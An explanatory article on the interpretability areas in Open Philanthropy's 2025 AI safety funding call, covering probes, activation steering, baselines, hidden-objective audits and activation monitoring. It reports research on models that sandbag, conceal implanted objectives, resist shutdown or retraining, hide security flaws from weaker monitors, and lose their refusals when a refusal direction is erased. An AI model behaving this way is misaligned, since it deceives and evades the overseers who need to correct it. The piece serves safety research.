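# Interpretability research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety

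## The 2025 call and its interpretability areas

Interpretability research studies which variables a neural network represents, how it computes with them, and whether people can use that knowledge to predict or change what the network does. In February 2025, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy made interpretability a large part of a call for research on technical AI safety, which concerns AI systems themselves rather than law or policy. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The call covered 21 research areas, eight of which concern either the internals of models or the design of models whose workings people can follow more easily.

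### Money and procedure

Open Philanthropy opened its *Request for Proposals* (2025) on 6 February 2025, having written the list of areas in consultation with its technical advisors. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could pay for research expenses such as computing power and access to commercial models, single projects of six months to two years, the start-up costs of a new academic laboratory, or general support for an existing nonprofit. They could also fund a new research organization, though Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for these applications.

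Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It then invited those it wanted to investigate further to send research plans, a timeline and a budget, and aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving the full proposal. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call would probably be enough. Open Philanthropy deliberately made the first step easy. It regarded the call partly as an experiment to gauge demand for safety funding, and it encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they would accept a grant.

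Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for applicants whom Open Philanthropy had told to revise and resubmit their expressions of interest. Others could also apply late, but faced a high bar and slower replies.

### The basic concepts

An example introduces the vocabulary that the eight areas share. Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model whether a patient may take two drugs together, and the model wrongly answers yes. The model may never have learned the correct information in training. Or it may have learned the information and given the answer despite internally representing it as false. The pharmacist reads the same words in either case. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah described the second possibility in a text that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted in *Interpretability* for an earlier Open Philanthropy call. He offered it as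 one way to define precisely what it would mean for a model to deliberately deceive its users.

A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. Olah compared them to the assembly instructions of a complex computer program. They determine what the network does, but nobody can work out the program just by reading them. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so the pharmacist's question and a question about the weather produce different activations. A forward pass is one run of this computation, from the input through the network's successive layers to a prediction of the next token (a word or part of one). A model writes an answer by repeating the forward pass for each token. Many models first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Reasoning that does not appear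 in that text has to happen inside the forward passes, where a reader cannot see it.

A feature is a variable that the network represents internally and uses in its computation. In the example, one feature might be whether the statement about the drugs is true. Features are hard to see in the activations because one layer may produce thousands of numbers for each token, and no single number has to represent whether the statement is true. Most attempts to find features therefore assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers.

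A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property. To build one for false statements, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs the model on each, and records the activations at some layer as a vector h. The simplest kind of probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The researcher adjusts w and b until p comes out close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones. A high p during the pharmacist's conversation would raise an alarm. It would not prove that the model itself represents the statement as false, because a probe can sometimes recover a property from activations even though the network has not learned to represent it.

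Steering changes a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, a researcher adds a fixed vector v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If v is the direction that separates truthful answers from untruthful ones, researchers hope that adding it will make truthful answers more common, including on questions not used to choose v.

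Probes and steering are white-box techniques because they use a model's weights or activations. Black-box techniques don't require insight into the model's internals. For example, the pharmacy could instruct the model in the prompt to admit uncertainty, or have a second model read each answer and flag the doubtful ones. Open Philanthropy also wanted white-box work to compete with finetuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. Finetuning changes the weights, but the person doing it doesn't have to understand what they do.

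A baseline is the method that researchers compare a new one against, and the choice of baseline can change whether a result looks useful. For example, a probe that catches 80 percent of a model's false answers would seem less useful if a second model, given only a good prompt and the text of the answers, caught 90 percent at the same rate of false alarms. In 2025 Open Philanthropy judged that interpretability had so far found limited real-world use, and that there were few known cases of its methods outperforming black-box ones. Comparisons with baselines therefore recur across the interpretability areas.

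### The guide and its marks

A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) (short for "technical AI safety request for proposals"), describes each of the 21 areas in detail. A typical entry opens with the problem, the motivation for working on it and recent papers. It then lists the eligibility criteria that a proposal must meet and the nice-to-have criteria that make it more attractive, along with example projects. In activation monitoring, for instance, comparison with strong baselines is required, while a focus on detecting falsehoods is only nice-to-have. A proposal for the pharmacist's lie detector would therefore be ineligible if it left out the comparison, even though it matches the funder's preference.

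The areas on interpretability benchmarks and rare misbehavior have no eligibility criteria, and the one on externalizing reasoning has no nice-to-have criteria. Open Philanthropy (2025) posted the guide on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and said it contained about a hundred example projects and links to hundreds of papers and blog posts. It hoped that people new to the field would use the guide as an introduction, and it invited readers to comment on its priorities.

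The call marks those priorities with stars and daggers. A star marks one of Open Philanthropy's favorite areas, where it was especially eager to fund work. A dagger marks an area with a high bar for funding. Open Philanthropy advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those with a dagger and, ideally, to pick one with a star. Of the 21 areas, eight have a star, three have a dagger, and ten have neither.

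The design of more transparent architectures is the only interpretability area with a dagger, which marked a high bar for proposals. The dagger did not mean that the funder thought a subject unimportant. Open Philanthropy called this area promising in the abstract but with "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". The bar was high partly because Open Philanthropy thought it might lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target ones.

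### Where interpretability sits

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call made interpretability one of four research directions. In the single section on it, Olah asked only for work on reverse engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. The 2025 call kept reverse engineering mainly as a task for small networks. It also included research on judging interpretability by its uses, building tests for it, and trying to get its benefits without human understanding.

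Open Philanthropy grouped the 21 research areas in its 2025 request for proposals into five clusters. Seven of the eight interpretability areas make up the "model transparency" cluster, and the eighth belongs to "trust from first principles".

| Area | Cluster | Mark | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Model transparency | Star | Can knowledge of a model's internals beat the best black-box technique at a useful, realistic task? |
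| Activation monitoring | Model transparency | None | How useful are probes for catching harmful actions by language models and agents? |
| Finding feature representations | Model transparency | None | Which features does a model represent, and what methods besides sparse autoencoders can find them? |
| Toy models for interpretability | Model transparency | None | Which small, simple networks can explain something puzzling about large ones? |
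| Externalizing reasoning | Model transparency | None | Can training produce a model that is very weak in one forward pass but much stronger with a long chain of thought? |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Model transparency | None | Which standard tasks should a good interpretability method be able to solve? |
| More transparent architectures | Model transparency | Dagger | Can researchers design language models that are much easier to interpret than today's? |
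| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Trust from first principles | Star | How likely is a harmful output that is too rare to turn up in random samples? |

(Sparse autoencoders, in the third row, are networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions. They were the most widely studied way of finding features when the call opened.)

Research areas in the transparency cluster require very different amounts of understanding. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund everything from "useful kludges" to methods that would break a model's whole mechanism into parts that people can understand and alter one at a time. Probes are near the kludge end because they can work even if nobody knows how the network produces the activations they read. Researchers look for features in an attempt to find the parts. Toy models are small enough to understand thoroughly, and benchmarks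 are meant to compare interpretability methods. Externalizing reasoning and more transparent architectures would instead replace a hard-to-read model with one that is easier to read.

The cluster "trust from first principles" starts from an analogy with engineering. People trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because validated theories explain how they work, not because of direct trial and error. Open Philanthropy wanted something comparable for AI, and thought it might be possible without any human understanding a particular model in full detail. Estimating rare misbehavior is the clearest case. If a model gives a dangerous answer about drug combinations once in a billion questions, a test of a million random questions has only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, yet ten billion questions from users would produce about ten. Open Philanthropy also worried that the situations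 that trigger bad behavior may be rare before deployment and common afterwards. Knowing how a model's activations are distributed might let researchers estimate the probability of a dangerous answer without first finding a question that triggers it.

The cluster's other area is the theoretical study of inductive biases, which covers why training produces the networks it does and when they generalize badly. It also covers how a network's internal structure develops, but it falls outside the eight interpretability areas because it concerns the training process more than the finished model.

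Other areas overlap too. Most of the tasks under "Applications of white-box techniques" also belong to other areas. Open Philanthropy suggested using interpretability to steer models, find inputs that make them misbehave, remove dangerous knowledge from them, design better probes and improve estimates of rare outputs. The entry on robust unlearning, in the adversarial machine learning cluster, includes a request for an unlearning method based on interpretability. A researcher with a new probe or a new way of altering activations could often have chosen between areas with different conditions.

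Only two of the eight interpretability areas have a star, compared with six of the other thirteen areas. Work in the applications area succeeds if it does a task better than the alternatives, and work in the other starred area succeeds if it estimates a probability accurately. Neither requires a full explanation of how a model works. In 2021, by contrast, Olah wanted methods with a plausible path to a complete mechanistic understanding of a network.

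### The two motivations

Open Philanthropy gave two motivations for its choice of areas, one concerning AI agents of roughly human ability and the other concerning superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability. It told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these motivations.

An agent here is a language model that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. At the start of 2025, the best agents could do some open-ended tasks that take people a few hours, but still failed at many that an expert finishes in a day. Open Philanthropy thought it prudent to prepare for systems that might automate most of knowledge workers' tasks within a few years. It particularly feared that such a system could accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, at a time when companies, governments and armed forces had given it real influence.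 It called the reasons for expecting this "plausible (but not conclusive)". As evidence, it cited AI systems that had sometimes acted strategically to avoid shutdown or retraining, and developers' failure to build models that reliably follow their specifications.

The superintelligence motivation starts from the expectation that many techniques that might work on those agents will later break down. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, but this fails once a model can deceive the raters. Efforts to monitor and restrict AI systems could fail if the systems learn to collude unnoticed, or to tell a test from a real opportunity to do harm. Open Philanthropy thought the remaining obstacles would take more than straightforward engineering. It wanted ways to predict how a model will act in new settings, either by making models' internals more transparent to people or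 by developing theories that predict their behavior.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier version of the call's page, that fundamental research in any field often takes years or even decades to yield usable techniques. It argued that the work could still be useful if dangerously superhuman systems take many years to arrive, or if society decides to slow AI development. If neither happens, increasingly capable AI assistants might automate the research. This is a little circular, since people would be relying on AI systems for research meant to show how far to trust AI systems. Open Philanthropy's reply was that work done now could make the early assistants more reliable, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

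The funder's reasoning suggests a rough division of the areas by motivation, though it did not assign them itself. Activation monitoring and the applications of white-box techniques apply most directly to near-human-level agents, because they try to catch or correct misbehavior using the partial understanding researchers already have. Externalizing reasoning probably belongs in the same group, because a model that can do little in a single forward pass is less able to plan without writing its reasoning down. This protection lasts only as long as people can follow what the model writes. Feature finding, toy models, benchmarks and transparent architectures build understanding more slowly, so they fit the superintelligence motivation better. So does estimating rare misbehavior, which is more theoretical. The two groups overlap. For example, better knowledge of how a model represents truth would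 immediately improve the pharmacist's lie detector.

### How far the list can serve as a map of the field

Open Philanthropy said that its choice of the 21 areas was biased toward those its grant evaluators knew, and that its priorities would probably change. It did not intend the list as a ranking of what matters most in AI safety, and it expected to fund some work outside the list, though applications within it had priority. A missing topic or star is therefore weak evidence about the merits of a line of research. The stars are better evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund in the spring of 2025 and felt able to judge.

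One researcher, commenting on the Alignment Forum version of the guide, *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, welcomed the call but regretted how little of it dealt with alignment in the narrow sense of building an AI system that does what its developer intended. The commenter thought that most areas, apart from the search for alternatives to adversarial training, were about evaluation or basic science that might pay off later. The commenter considered this work good and worth a lot of effort, but not all the effort, and conceded that much of the missing research needs near-frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which suits AI companies better than universities.

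The complaint is about half right for interpretability. Probes, benchmarks, toy models, feature finding and probability estimates all produce knowledge about a model without changing it. But steering and unlearning, both within the applications area, change what a model does, and externalizing reasoning and transparent architectures would change how developers build one. The commenter acknowledged that externalized reasoning can make alignment easier. The commenter also thought estimates of rare misbehavior could help if developers were willing to train models against them, but the guide did not make that a core requirement and the commenter did not expect it to happen.

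## Applications of white-box techniques

People can often use a partial understanding of a neural network long before they understand it fully. Open Philanthropy therefore starred research that applies white-box techniques to real tasks. It wanted the results themselves, and also thought pursuing them was a good way to develop better techniques for monitoring and engineering models.

### The tasks

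Open Philanthropy described steering in more detail than the area's other tasks. It wanted researchers to compare steering with prompting and finetuning, and to test some researchers' belief that steering generalizes better than either from a small set of examples, for instance when making a model more truthful or less likely to refuse requests. It also wanted researchers to look for situations in which prompting and finetuning fail. Possible examples were a model that keeps concealing information after a prompt has told it to be open, and a task that needs a very long and detailed prompt.

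Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, a developer who tests it for dangerous abilities will underestimate them. White-box methods might reveal the sandbagging or undo it. Open Philanthropy also suggested looking for parts of a model's weights that amount to noise. Removing them might improve the model in a way that people can understand, unlike ordinary further training.

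A third task was to find adversarial inputs, which make a model misbehave. Researchers could identify which features cause a model to refuse a request, and use this to explain why some jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) work better than others. They could also search for activation changes that produce bad behavior, then look for real inputs that have the same effect.

The other three tasks, unlearning, better probes and estimates of rare outputs, also have areas of their own in the call.

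### The black-box baseline criterion

The area's only eligibility criterion was that a project compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for its task. Open Philanthropy mentioned prompt engineering as a baseline and, where appropriate, supervised finetuning, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. The white-box method did not have to outperform the black-box one. In Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs, one of the two studies the funder gave as examples, the black-box method performed better.

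A weak baseline can make an easy task look hard. In 2024 Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a technique that deletes SAE features related to an unwanted concept from a classifier. They tested it on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to validate the technique, because deleting gendered words from the text also works well. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and was therefore less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated one.

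Open Philanthropy also described a design for such studies. A researcher specifies an objective and a set of affordances (the data and model access the methods may use), then tests whether any white-box technique, alone or combined with black-box techniques, outperforms the best black-box technique.

Suppose a research group proposes to stop a pharmacy's assistant from giving confident answers about drug combinations when it doesn't know the answer. A model that declined every question would never be confidently wrong, so the objective has to measure both how often the model gives a confident wrong answer and how often it declines a question it could have answered correctly. For affordances, the group gives every method the same open-weight model, the same 200 example conversations and the same computing budget. It rules out using a second model to check each answer, because the pharmacy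 needs fast replies. This excludes a strong black-box baseline, so the group has to justify the exclusion in its proposal.

One member of the group then spends a week writing prompts, another finetunes the model, and a third computes a steering vector. They tune each method on a separate set of questions and run the final versions on 3,000 new ones, about drugs that none of the examples mention. Their invented results are:

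| Method | Confident wrong answers | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 12% | 5% |
| Finetuning | 10% | 6% |
| Steering | 11% | 14% |
| Best prompt and finetuning | 8% | 6% |
| Best prompt and steering | 6% | 6% |

Finetuning does better than steering alone on both measures. Steering combined with the prompt leads to fewer confident errors than any black-box option, and to no more declined questions than the black-box combination. The group needs the black-box combination as a comparison to tell whether the gain came from the model's internals or just from using two methods. The result would also hold only for these affordances. With 20,000 examples, finetuning might do better, and a group that could reach the model only through a company's interface could not steer it at all.

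Equal affordances are hard to arrange in practice. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with two kinds of finetuning on 11 tasks, with little data for each. The steering methods use one dataset to find a direction and a second to set its strength. The finetuning methods use only the second, because they learn from written answers and the first has only labels for whole prompts. As a result, the steering methods use information that the finetuning methods do not. A prompt could have included some of those labeled examples, but the comparison has no prompting baseline.

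### How steering works

The layers of a language model read from and add to a vector called the residual stream. To steer the model, a researcher usually replaces that vector, h, with h + αv at one layer, and the later layers use the result. For example, suppose h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. The amount of v in h is the dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. With a strength of α = 5, the new vector is (6, 5), and the amount of v in it is 6 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.6, which is 5 more than before. A negative α would reduce the amount of v.

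Choosing v and α is the hard part. If α is too small, it has no noticeable effect, and if it is too large, the later layers receive a vector unlike any they processed in training and the model's answers get worse.

There are several ways to get v, and the simplest is a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model they studied, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

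r = (mean for harmful instructions) − (mean for harmless instructions)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" finds a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests, and erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another source of directions. An SAE learns a large dictionary of them from unlabeled text, so a researcher can pick the one that seems to match a concept without collecting examples of it.

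### The studies behind the criterion

Open Philanthropy cited the refusal experiment as a reason to think that steering might generalize well from limited data. The experiment used only 256 instructions and is strong evidence that a single direction has a large effect on refusal. But that result alone does not meet the criterion, because it does not show whether steering adjusts refusals better than a prompt or finetuning would with the same instructions.

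The funder's main example of SAE steering was Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Durmus and colleagues. They chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from an SAE for the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered the model with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and measured the effect on two tests of knowledge and two of bias. For all 29 features, accuracy on general knowledge remained fairly stable at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

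Within this range, steering worked, but its effects did not always match the features' names. Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to a strength of 5 cut the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent, but the overall bias score fell by only about 3 percent. Raising a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. The effects on political questions were larger and more surprising. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration raised it by 3.9 percent.

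Open Philanthropy summarized this work as finding that SAE steering did not outperform prompt engineering at reducing bias, but the evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. Anthropic compared the two only in preliminary experiments on the abortion and immigration questions, where prompting had the intended effects and affected other topics about as much as steering did. The team listed the limited comparison with other techniques among the gaps in its work and called for more comprehensive studies. The study therefore provides evidence about side effects but does not meet the criterion. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Steering that made the model refuse harmful requests more often also made it refuse harmless ones more often and lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

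Karvonen and colleagues (2024) had a more favorable result, on a problem that the startup Benchify had encountered. Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many different inputs to find bugs. The tests were more reliable without regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them. Its prompt already held many other instructions, and when Benchify changed the prompt to fix this problem, the model began to neglect some of those instructions.

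Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features to detect when a model was starting to use regular expressions and steered it away only then, so the intervention had few side effects. This worked better than prompting or steering with directions from supervised probes.

Of the early studies, this comes closest to the criterion. Open Philanthropy used it as an example of a proper comparison, but added that it would be keen to see finetuning in such comparisons too. Karvonen and colleagues also had not tested regenerating the output. Software can easily spot a regular expression in finished code, so Benchify could have discarded those tests and asked for new ones. If a model breaks one rule 10 percent of the time, it needs an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts for each acceptable answer. If it breaks each of 20 independent rules that often, it needs 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2, so regenerating becomes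 less practical as rules are added. Benchify had not put the steering system into use when the study was published. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in the post on which Marks was commenting, regarded SAE successes of this sort as largely niche or contrived, since a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

### Later comparisons with prompting and finetuning

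Shortly before the call opened, Wu and colleagues (2025) published AxBench, the first large comparison to put prompting, finetuning and activation steering through the same test. It covers 500 concepts. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while each method tries to bring a concept such as baseball into the answer. A second language model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

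3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore cannot score well by filling its answers with references to baseball and ignoring the poem.

In AxBench, prompting did much better than SAE steering, and also better than LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. Even simple white-box methods beat the SAEs. AxBench meets the criterion, but its task suits prompting, because a user can get a poem about baseball by asking for one. The result is less informative about behavior that is hard to describe in an instruction.

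Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench underestimated SAEs because their features were poorly labeled. They used Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of small open models. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular topic tag on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, instead of having a language model describe each feature. They kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each one separately. On several forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

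The comparison with prompting is fair, since both methods worked with the same labels and instructions. The comparison with LoRA is looser because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts, and they had selected concepts that the SAE represented well. They conceded that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to respond to prompts. They also described feature steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

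Other researchers tried to improve steering itself. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte treated a prompt as an intervention on activations and trained a simpler intervention to copy its effect. A prompt's effect varies in strength from token to token, which popular steering methods do not reproduce. Their method estimates a separate strength for each token and compared favorably with prompting on AxBench and at giving a model a persona. Prompting remained better on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following, because its instructions are too complex to express as a change along one direction.

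*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) has perhaps the most encouraging result for white-box methods. Its technique beat prompting on truthfulness, personality traits and emotion in all three models tested, although prompting remained strongest on AxBench. Truthfulness is much closer than baseball to what the funder wanted. However, the result does not show whether finetuning would do better. A fair test would also tune the prompts as much as the steering method, whose best scores depend on settings chosen for each task.

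In the most thorough comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full finetuning. They measured whether each method introduced the intended concept and what else it changed, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They tested each adjustable method at a range of strengths to see how much damage accompanied each level of success in introducing the concept.

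Every activation steering method that introduced concepts more successfully than the better prompting method also did more damage overall. For example, on the larger model, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers at every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but it also caused an average drop of 0.12 on the normalized scale for side effects. The method might have seemed better than prompting to someone who looked only at the concept score. Yang and colleagues still saw a use for steering because developers can adjust its strength to reach very strong effects that a prompt may not produce.

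They also found some evidence on whether steering generalizes well. When they trained the methods in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. The methods differed sharply in how much training data they needed, so the results don't support a general claim about steering with few examples.

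This study meets the criterion more fully than any other steering comparison here, but it has limitations. Full finetuning covered only 20 of the 500 concepts because of cost. The conclusion about side effects depends on how the researchers combined them into one number. The models date from 2024 and have 2 and 9 billion parameters. Newer models follow long instructions better, which probably makes prompting even harder to beat, though it could also make it harder to expose a model that conceals something by prompting it. Other steering studies still neglect the finetuning half of the criterion. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) observes that they mainly compare steering methods with each other or with prompts.

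### Finding hidden objectives

Auditors have to find out whether a model has an objective that its developers would not want. Unlike researchers running steering experiments, they don't start with a known behavior to change. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have such an objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

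The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and reading training data takes no knowledge of a model's internals, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The team game does not meet the funder's criterion, because the teams differed in more than their use of white-box methods. A later part of the study came much closer to what the funder had in mind. It compared SAEs with semantic search, a black-box method that finds passages by their meaning, and found semantic search to be a good alternative for searching the training data. Marks afterwards concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than the team had realized.

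*AuditBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on a larger scale. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models were also trained not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools to measure how much each tool helped.

White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box ones. The most effective of these had other models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. This meets the criterion, and it bears on the funder's suggestion that white-box methods might succeed where a model conceals information in spite of the prompt. Direct questions failed on these models by design, yet more inventive prompting still beat the white-box tools. The result calls for caution because a behavior that researchers implant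 may be easier to draw out than one that develops by accident. The test also measures what an agent can do with a tool, so a white-box tool could score badly because the agent interprets its output poorly.

### Benchmarks and failures

The first of the area's two nice-to-have criteria was that other researchers could turn a project's measure of success into a reproducible benchmark. AxBench shows why Open Philanthropy wanted this. Wu and colleagues fixed its instructions and scoring, so Jørgensen and Hansen could challenge the result for SAEs by changing the labels, and later teams could show how far a new steering method had narrowed the gap. The drawback of a shared benchmark is that researchers tend to improve whatever it measures. AxBench does not measure whether steering damages a model's mathematical ability or its resistance to jailbreaks, and methods that beat prompting on existing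 benchmarks lost that advantage when Yang and colleagues counted such damage.

The second aim was to find out exactly what goes wrong when interpretability techniques fail. Open Philanthropy expected many of the goals on its list to be out of reach for current techniques, because those techniques do not describe the model's real computation faithfully enough.

Anthropic pointed out that researchers identify SAE features by the text that activates them, which doesn't guarantee that steering with a feature will have a matching effect on what the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang and colleagues selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering in three models by 52.52 percent over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the more interpretable ones were no better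 for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed bad labeling. When they matched features to topics more carefully, the features mostly had the effects their labels suggested, and also filtering for causal effect helped only a little. The two findings are compatible if a feature's effect matches its meaning more closely for plain topics like baseball than for other concepts. If so, SAE steering would be least predictable for concepts like bias or deception, which matter most for safety.

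Refusal also turned out to involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of these directions has much the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind, including unwarranted ones. An analysis with SAEs suggests that the categories share a core set of features, while other features shape how the model words its refusal. This would explain why the original method works so widely and why it is poorly suited to adjusting one kind of refusal without affecting the rest.

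### Whether white-box methods must win alone

Most of these comparisons test each method separately, so they show only whether steering could replace prompting. Developers rarely have to choose between steering and prompting. They already prompt and finetune their models, and they need to know whether adding steering would improve those models further. Open Philanthropy allowed for this when it wrote that a black-box technique might beat a white-box one but lose to a combination of the two.

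The value of combining methods depends on whether they fail in the same places. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 test conversations. A better prompt fixes 80 of them and steering fixes 50. If all 50 are among the 80, steering adds nothing. If 15 of the 50 are among the 20 that the prompt missed, the two together could fix as many as 95. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show how much steering adds. Steering can also make a model worse at following the prompt, so researchers need to test the combination itself rather than add up separate results.

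In the fuzz-testing case, the long prompt handled most of the requirements, and steering handled the one it could not. Supplementing prompts in this way is probably a more realistic role for white-box methods than replacing prompts. This suggests that benchmarks understate the value of white-box methods when they score them separately from prompting.

A mixture of methods is also more likely to meet the standard by accident, since almost any addition to a good prompt may help a little after enough tuning. One safeguard is to compare the mixture with the best combination of black-box methods, as in the pharmacy example. Another is to replace the chosen direction with a meaningless one, as Yang and colleagues did by shuffling the training examples before computing the difference of means. If the meaningless direction improves the mixture just as much, the improvement did not come from knowledge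 of the model's internals.

White-box methods may still have to work without much help in some cases. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when developers have no data that isolates the part they care about. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. If the two agree in every available example, finetuning on those examples cannot teach the model which one to report. Another commenter did not expect this problem to arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. The objective-and-affordances design could test this directly. One team would get a fixed number of hours to create better examples, another would get the same time to study the model's internals, and both would then try to remove the same unwanted behavior.

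## Activation monitoring

Activation monitoring is meant to help developers notice a model's harmful behavior so they can correct it. A probe scores the model's activations while the model runs, and a high score can block the answer or trigger a closer check.

The usual alternative to probes is a second model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy thought probes might do better where the second model is weaker than the first, misses subtle faults in its output, or colludes with it. For example, a coding agent might hide a security flaw in a long program. A weaker reviewer may miss it, but if the agent internally represents the code as insecure, a probe might detect that without analyzing the code. As of early 2025, however, Open Philanthropy knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight.

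### From activations to an alarm

Written out for a layer with n activations, the formula for a linear probe is:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had learned the weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −1. The sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67.

The probe learns its weights from labeled examples. The penalty for each example is −ln p if it is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. With p = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.40 for a harmful example and 1.10 for a harmless one. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average penalty and leaves the monitored model unchanged.

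The developer then has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Say the developer scores 1,000 harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that 10 of them exceed it, which gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If 40 of 50 harmful conversations exceed the threshold, the probe's recall, or the share of harmful cases it catches, is 80 percent. A lower threshold would raise both rates, so comparing two monitors fairly means measuring their recall at the same false-positive rate.

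A probe's false positive rate has to be very low when harm is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million daily conversations are harmful, and a probe detects 80% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch about 80 harmful conversations a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real.

Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure needs no threshold, but it can hide false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of harmless conversations score above every harmful one, and the other 98 percent score below them all. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent the probe catches none of the harmful conversations.

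### A baseline that depends on the labels

The baseline that Open Philanthropy required depended on how many labels the applicants had. Those with plenty of labels had to finetune the monitored model itself as a classifier, but if labels were scarce, the relevant baseline might be a model that was only prompted to classify.

The rule makes sense because a probe and a finetuned classifier can learn from the same examples. Given 10,000 labeled conversations, finetuning can adjust the whole network to the task, while a linear probe can only reweight activations that the model already produces. With that much data, a probe may beat a prompted model only because it was trained on the labels. With 20 examples, finetuning could easily overfit to accidental patterns in the data, while a prompt that describes the bad behavior needs no examples.

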